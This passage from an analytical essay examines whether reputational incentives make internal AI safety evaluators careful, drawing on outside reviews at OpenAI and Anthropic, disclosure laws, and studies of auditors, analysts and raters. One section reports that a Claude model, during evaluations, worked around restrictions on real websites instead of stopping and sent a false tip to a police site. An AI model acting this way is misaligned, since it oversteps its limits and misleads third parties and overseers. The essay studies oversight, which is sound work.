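Apollo was still dissatisfied in December. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

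The narrow access matters less when Transluce is looking for a broken grader, because it mainly needs the transcripts and the test's code. To learn whether a manager told the evaluator to stop checking, it would need to talk freely with the evaluator or read her messages. Without that access, a reviewer could blame the evaluator for a shortcut that somebody else had ordered.

Altman was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had made a similar pledge to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to his company. Amodei compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR's staff had started work under this arrangement. It said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026),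 Anthropic gave the six company equipment and access to internal tools but can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

Three weeks later METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed a report Anthropic had issued in August. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's 15 July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other non-public data.

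This is an unusually direct check on a developer's published claims, and it distinguished the company's overall conclusion from one of the judgments behind it. It doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic was careless, because two careful people could easily have disagreed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, explains that much of the confidential evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine them.

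Outsiders would struggle to judge who was right. Anthropic removed from this second document most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see, as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

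The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR doesn't deserve this trust. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that some of those employees also use. He thinks many of METR's staff would fail the independence rules for accountants. He adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

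METR's review gives some evidence against the first objection, since METR publicly questioned one of Anthropic's safety judgments. But friends can disagree politely about a threshold and still avoid accusing each other of careless work. They may also share assumptions about which risks matter, which would make them tend to make the same mistakes and make a second reading less useful. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR depends on Anthropic's permission, while a bank supervisor has legal powers.

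### Anthropic's unintended actions

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a problem with how it ran its own tests. During evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* and called their impact minimal.

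In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, according to Fortune and The Business Times. The police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The Hugging Face incident had already drawn attention to how OpenAI ran its tests. These cases raised similar questions about Anthropic, including whether the evaluators had checked which websites a model could reach and whether anyone had read the transcripts soon after the tests. Readers could not have answered either question from a system card that reported only the model's scores, and a badly contained test could still have produced an accurate score.

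Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents the most obvious way the problem could recur, but it doesn't show that evaluators became more careful, because the rule protects websites even if nobody reads another transcript. It may also make some tests less realistic, and so easier for a model to recognise as tests. An evaluator would then need to be more careful to get an equally informative result.

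The disclosure probably had little effect on the career incentives of the people who ran the tests. The police criticised Anthropic as a company, and outsiders could not easily connect a particular evaluator with the tip. The evaluator's managers could, but they may have approved the internet access themselves.

### What the law makes developers publish

Developers also face legal duties to disclose their safety work. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish certain summaries before or when they release a new frontier model. These cover their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It also protects employees who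 assess or manage critical safety risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, look for systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Much of the detailed documentation goes to regulators rather than to the public. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was not yet in force in early December 2026. From 1 January 2027, it will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours.

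These laws could make evaluators more careful without affecting their reputations. A company that fears a fine may order its staff to document every check, and an evaluator may obey simply because her manager will ask for the file. Much of the extra work could go into the documents themselves, as in the checklist example. California's protection against retaliation could also help by reducing what an evaluator risks when she reports a problem, though it protects reports of a serious danger better than reports of a vague worry about three transcripts.

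### Whether anyone has become more careful

The outside review of gpt-oss is the clearest published case of a check changing a developer's internal testing. OpenAI's staff improved their method because experts told them how. They might have accepted the advice without thinking about their reputations, and nobody reported whether they checked their next evaluation more carefully. Transluce's review has barely begun. METR's review shows that outsiders can question a published judgment, but it doesn't measure how anyone at Anthropic worked before or afterwards.

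Even a clear improvement in 2027 would be hard to explain, because the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's disclosure, the chief executives' pledges, the White House accord and new legal powers in Europe all came within about four months. If OpenAI's evaluators read twice as many transcripts next year, they might be worried about what Transluce will write, frightened by what happened at Hugging Face, following new orders, or using better tools.

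A developer could separate these causes with an experiment. It would randomly choose which evaluations outsiders will review, tell the evaluators in advance, and use its logs to count how many transcripts they open and how many graders they check by hand. Among the reviewed evaluations, it would also randomly choose whether the outsiders name the person responsible in their published report. Her managers would receive the same information either way. If named evaluators took more care than unnamed ones, that would suggest they were concerned about their reputation outside the company. If both groups improved equally, pressure from managers or the prospect of an expert reading their work would be a likelier explanation. No developer appears to have tried this, although companies with embedded evaluators already have most of what they need.

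## Evidence from auditors, analysts and other evaluators

Researchers have tested parts of Holmström's theory on students, footballers, accountants, stock analysts and pollution auditors. Some tested whether people work harder when their reputations depend on it. Others studied what behavior people's careers reward, which matters just as much, because someone whose career depends on her reputation may be protecting a reputation for leniency.

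None of these people does quite the same job as an internal safety evaluator. How similar the jobs are depends mainly on who pays for the work, whether individuals sign it, how soon mistakes are discovered, and whether an outsider can repeat it.

### Students bidding for one another

In most real jobs, researchers can't tell what employers already know about a worker's ability. Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009), in *Career concerns incentives*, avoided this problem by creating small labour markets with 84 students in Bonn and London. In each group of seven, three students played managers and four played firms for twelve rounds. In each round, every manager had a random ability between 0 and 19, which she didn't know. She chose an effort level, also between 0 and 19, and paid more for higher effort. The firms then bid for her. The firm that hired her earned her ability minus her wage, so her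 effort added nothing to its earnings and could only make her look more able.

In half of the groups, firms saw only the sum of a manager's ability and effort. In the other half, they saw her ability separately, so effort could not improve their opinion of her and the theory predicts no effort. Average effort was 6.96 when ability was hidden and 4.17 when it was visible, a difference that chance alone would produce only about one time in a hundred. The firms also behaved much as Holmström assumed. An extra unit of effort raised the average wage offer by 0.43 when ability was hidden, about as much as an extra unit of ability did, but by only 0.02 when ability was visible.

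The experiment supports the direction of Holmström's prediction better than its size. The model predicts no effort from managers whose abilities are visible, but they averaged more than 4 units. Koch and colleagues attribute this to mistakes, which could only raise effort from zero, and average effort in these groups did fall to about 3 as the students gained experience. Career concerns therefore explain closer to 3 units of effort than 7. The students also earned only about €10 each, and luck played no part in a manager's result.

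An earlier experiment by Irlenbusch and Sliwka (2006) had the opposite result, with average effort of 3.56 when ability was hidden and 5.50 when it was visible. In their version, firms profited from effort and paid a wage before managers chose how hard to work, so a manager could repay a generous wage with effort. Koch and colleagues think this reciprocity hid the effect of career concerns. Both motives could affect an evaluator, because her employer benefits from her care and can partly observe it. If she feels well treated, she may work harder when her manager can tell her effort from her ability, although in Holmström's model being able to tell them apart would remove her incentive to work hard.

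### Footballers hoping for selection

*Effort in Nomination Contests* (Miklós-Thal and Ullrich, 2010) uses the 2008 European football championship as a natural experiment. German clubs employ players of many nationalities. When a country qualified for the championship, its players had a new reason to impress their national coach, while their clubmates from countries that had not qualified did not. The study followed 164 players from participating countries and 81 others over two seasons.

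The effect depended on a player's chance of selection, which the researchers estimated from the share of his country's last 15 matches he had played in. After his country qualified, a player who had appeared in 30% of them received about 8% more passes per minute and spent about 9% more time on the pitch. Players who had appeared in more than about 60–70% of the matches did worse than before, and those most likely to be selected seem to have held back in duels for the ball, where injuries are common. Players with no recent appearances did not change significantly.

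A player is either picked for the squad or not, so a slightly better reputation matters a lot to a player whose selection is in doubt and hardly at all to one who is certain to be in or out. A developer with one senior post to fill may similarly motivate only the two or three evaluators who could plausibly get it. The favourite may even avoid a difficult test that could go wrong.

Age mattered too. According to ZEW's *Uncertainty Creates Incentives for Footballers*, 20-year-olds competing for selection had 4.5 more ball contacts per match than other players their age, while 30-year-olds competing for selection had about one fewer than others their age. The average was 57. This fits Holmström's prediction that people work hardest when young, although young players also have more years to benefit from selection.

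The main weakness is that the researchers inferred effort from performance, which also depends on club coaches and teammates. Only 59 of the 164 players from participating countries had any recent national appearances, so the most important results rest on a fairly small group. A later version, *Career Prospects and Effort Incentives* (2014), reports the same pattern. But footballers' work is extremely public, and the national coach and the fans want the same thing from them, while few evaluators have such a clear record or an audience so easy to please.

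### Putting an auditor's name on the audit

An audit partner leads the team that checks a company's accounts. In some countries, the published audit report used to carry only the firm's name, much as a system card carries only the developer's. Several governments and regulators have since required firms to name the partner, hoping to make partners more careful.

British audit partners have had to sign their reports for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) compared audits before and after the change, using companies in the United States and other European countries as controls. One sign of a poor audit is a large abnormal accrual, an accounting adjustment that the company's circumstances don't explain and that may disguise its true profits. In a sample of 2,104 observations, abnormal accruals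 fell by 0.041 in Britain relative to the controls. Researchers usually express this measure as a share of the company's assets. Companies also became less likely to meet an earnings threshold, according to *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, which suggests that fewer were adjusting their accounts to reach one. Audit fees also rose after the change.

This is the most encouraging evidence that naming people makes them more careful. But the rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious, and comparisons with foreign companies may not fully account for those reasons.

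American audit firms have had to name the partner in charge of each audit since 31 January 2017, though only in a separate form that the regulator posts on its website. In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) first compared more than 2,000 companies before and after the rule and found that abnormal accruals fell. In *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019) also studied the rule's first year and concluded that audit quality had risen significantly.

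Cunningham and colleagues then added control groups. One was companies that had already identified the partner at their annual meeting and posted a recording or transcript online, and another was companies whose auditors had signed their reports just before the rule took effect. On eight of nine measures of quality, the companies newly affected by the rule did not differ significantly from these controls. On the ninth, they became quicker to recognise bad news in their earnings. Their audit fees rose about 4% compared with the first control group, but not significantly compared with the second.

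The American study was large enough to detect an effect like Britain's. Its 95% confidence interval for abnormal accruals, using the first control group, ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014, which excludes the British figure. Li worked on both studies, so a difference in the researchers' expectations probably doesn't explain the contrast either. The American study's main weakness is that it covers only the first year. On average, 786 days pass between the start of a period with misstated accounts and the announcement of a correction, so the researchers had to estimate how likely errors were instead of counting them.

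One possible explanation is that signing a report feels more personal than being named on a form. But the Netherlands also introduced a signature requirement, and *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) found no substantial change in Dutch audits afterwards, as Cunningham and colleagues report. Another is that American partners already had enough to fear from inspectors and lawsuits, and their clients knew who they were. In Holmström's terms, the rule gave the people whose opinions mattered to the partners little new information. Naming an evaluator in a system card may likewise tell her managers nothing new, but she probably has less to fear from lawsuits than an American auditor, so being named could affect her more.

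Naming evaluators may also make them more cautious without making them more careful. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that auditors issued more warnings that a company might not survive after the American rule, and that more of these warnings were false alarms. Concern for reputation kept evaluators quiet in the lemons example, but it may lead auditors to warn more often, because a company's collapse without a warning is highly visible. The auditing result is also uncertain, because a new accounting standard on how managers disclose such doubts took effect at about the same time. Cunningham and colleagues left these warnings out of their study for that reason.

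*What's in a Name? Reputation and Monitoring in the Audit Market*, a theoretical paper, identifies another drawback of naming individuals. Partners in an audit firm check one another's work partly because they share a reputation. If the public blames only the named partner for a bad audit, the colleague who reviews it has less reason to be thorough. An AI developer could have the same problem if it named the person who ran a test but not the people who reviewed it.

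### What stock analysts' careers reward

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings, usually under their own names, and within months everyone can see how accurate they were, so if any career rewards accuracy, theirs should. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 American brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000. They had no data on pay, so they looked at which analysts moved to more or less prestigious houses.

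Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, those who issued many forecasts above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. For example, if 10 in 100 ordinary analysts moved up, about 15 in 100 of the most accurate and about 19 in 100 of the most optimistic would move up.

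This is probably because optimistic forecasts help a brokerage house sell shares and win business from the companies it covers. When an analyst's employer had underwritten a company's shares (helped sell them to investors), accuracy mattered less to her career and optimism mattered more. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock-market boom of the late 1990s. Hong and Kubik mention Jonathan Cohen, a Merrill Lynch analyst whose valuation models did not support technology companies' projections. He left, and the firm hired Henry Blodget, who readily accepted the projections. After the shares Blodget had championed collapsed, Merrill Lynch assigned him to cover Microsoft, a job many analysts wanted.

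The study shows that employers don't necessarily value accuracy above everything else, even when there is a public record of it. It doesn't show that anyone worked harder, or that optimism itself caused the promotions, since optimistic analysts may have been better at winning clients in other ways. Like the analysts' employers, an AI developer profits when its evaluators are optimistic, at least until something goes wrong, and its market is booming much as the stock market was in the late 1990s.

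*Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced colleagues to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over forecasts that departed from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. A junior evaluator in the same position would have good reason to test carefully, but also to avoid being the only person to call a model dangerous.

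### When a good reputation is worth less

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to default, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. An agency can please a client with a generous rating, but if it does this too often, investors will stop trusting its ratings. Its reputational stake therefore depends on how much future business it expects a good reputation to bring.

In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied what happened when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings of corporate bonds in 1997 and about a third in 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. Where its share was higher, the other two agencies' ratings were more generous and matched bond prices less closely.

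Their ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In industries where Fitch was weak, borrowers that Standard & Poor's rated risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated safe. Where Fitch was strong, they were only 2.2 times as likely. If 1% of the borrowers rated safe defaulted in both cases, about 8% of those rated risky would default where Fitch was weak and about 2% where it was strong, so the rating would have lost most of its value as a warning.

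This is what Holmström's theory would predict if competition reduced the profits that the older agencies could expect from a good reputation. But Becker and Milbourn can't rule out another explanation, that borrowers could now threaten to take their business to a more generous agency. Fitch's expansion also wasn't a random experiment, because Fitch chose where to expand. The researchers checked that it hadn't simply grown where borrowing was booming or defaults were hard to predict, and they addressed some of the remaining doubt by predicting its growth from its market share in 1995.

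Competition doesn't always have this effect. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that competition weakens agencies' tendency to inflate ratings of government debt to gain market share.

The comparison with internal evaluators is loose because the study measures the reputation of rating agencies, not that of their employees. The study is probably more relevant to outside testing organisations. If these organisations compete for access to a developer's models and the developer chooses among them, a new competitor could make all of them more lenient.

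### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest experiment on people who check others' work comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At these prices, many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

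Independent engineers took their own readings and found that 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, with many of the false figures just below it. The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, but it thought the reports were so unreliable that it barely looked at them. Factories wanted lenient auditors, and Duflo and colleagues argue that this gave auditors an incentive to build "a reputation for leniency". In the sign example, the factories are an audience that makes s negative.

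The researchers worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, for two years:

| | Ordinary rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The factory pays, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checking | Very little | Engineers repeat a random 20% of readings, typically 10 days later |
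| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the fee varies from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

False reports of compliance fell by 80%, from 29% of readings to about 6%. The factories then cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. The dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

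The reform worked better than most of its kind, but the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from concern for reputation, because it combined four changes. Auditors were randomly assigned, so they no longer gained future business by pleasing the factory, and a central fund paid them, so the factory couldn't withhold their fee. Repeat measurements let the regulator detect carelessness and lying, and auditors may have worried about losing future assignments even in the first year, when the rules set no penalty for inaccuracy. That worry would be a career concern, but any of the other changes could also have made auditors more honest. Some non-randomized evidence suggests that the second-year bonuses helped on their own.

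The changes also depended on one another. Duflo and colleagues argue that repeat measurements alone would have had little effect, because factories would still have rehired the lenient auditors. Higher pay alone would have been easy to undermine with side payments. If the researchers had tried each change separately, they might have found that none did much, even though the package worked.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Comparing each firm's reports under the two sets of rules gave the same result, with firms reporting more honestly where they knew someone might check. The new rules therefore didn't simply attract more honest auditors. This also suggests that the firms weren't mainly trying to build a general reputation for accuracy, since that would have given them a reason to report accurately everywhere.

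The researchers estimate that an auditor who began to take proper measurements spent about 26,000 rupees more per factory, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. Some auditors gained from the change, but many had little extra profit to lose if the regulator struck them off. The higher fee therefore probably did not work mainly by making the job more valuable to keep.

A researcher might isolate the effect of reputation by publishing each auditor's accuracy and changing nothing else. In Gujarat, this could have made auditing worse, because factories could have used the scores to choose the least accurate auditors. An AI developer could have a similar problem if it published its evaluators' records and let product managers choose who tested their models.

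The embedded pilots at OpenAI most resemble the repeat measurements. Transluce can check the evaluators' work, but OpenAI still pays the evaluators, decides what they test and can dismiss them. If evaluators respond as the auditors in Gujarat did, outside checks will do much less to make them careful as long as managers keep rewarding leniency.

### How close each profession comes

| | Who pays | Are individuals named? | When errors surface | Can outsiders repeat the work? |
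|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety evaluators | The developer whose models they test | Rarely | Months later, or never | Partly, if the developer allows it |
| Footballers | Their clubs | Always | At once | No, but anyone can watch |
| Company auditors | The company they audit, through their firm | In Britain and the US, the partner in charge | Often after about two years | Only with access to the company's records |
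| Stock analysts | A brokerage house that may do business with the company | Usually | Within months | Yes, by making their own forecasts |
| Credit raters | Usually the borrower | The agency's name matters most | After years, if at all | Partly, from accounts and bond prices |
| Gujarat's auditors | The factory, or a central fund under the new rules | The regulator and the factory know the audit firm | Within weeks if someone checks, otherwise perhaps never | Yes, by measuring again soon afterwards |

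Company auditors are the closest match to internal AI safety evaluators in how slowly errors surface and how hard it is for outsiders to repeat the work. But auditors' incentives are stronger in some ways, because they can lose their professional licences and must satisfy inspectors.

Stock analysts are closer to evaluators in who pays them, because they work for a firm that may profit from favourable conclusions. Their forecasts are easy to check, yet optimism was associated with promotion at least as strongly as accuracy was. An evaluator's accuracy is much harder to judge, so it would be even easier for her employer to reward agreeable results without realising it.

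Gujarat's auditors did work that is unusually easy to repeat. In one respect, a saved AI model is even easier to retest than a factory, because it doesn't change from week to week as emissions do. But engineers agree on how to measure emissions, while two competent evaluators can test the same model with different harnesses and token budgets and get very different results. A developer that paid evaluators for agreeing with a retest might therefore punish the one who had elicited more of the model's ability.

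All of these auditors work outside the organisation they judge. Corporate internal auditors are closer to internal safety evaluators in this respect, because they check their own employer's accounts and controls. Outsiders seldom see their reports or learn their names, so studies of how their companies promote them would be especially relevant.

Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of two teams inside one credit-rating agency, both of which judged complex bundles of debt. One team handled the business side of ratings, and the other monitored ratings internally. The monitoring team was more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted which ratings the agency later lowered. The monitors may have had better information or more skill, so this doesn't prove that distance from clients made them more accurate. But both teams had the same employer and the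 same public reputation to protect, so the agency's reputation alone can't explain why one did better. An AI developer that moves its evaluators into the teams that build and launch its models may lose a similar advantage in accuracy.
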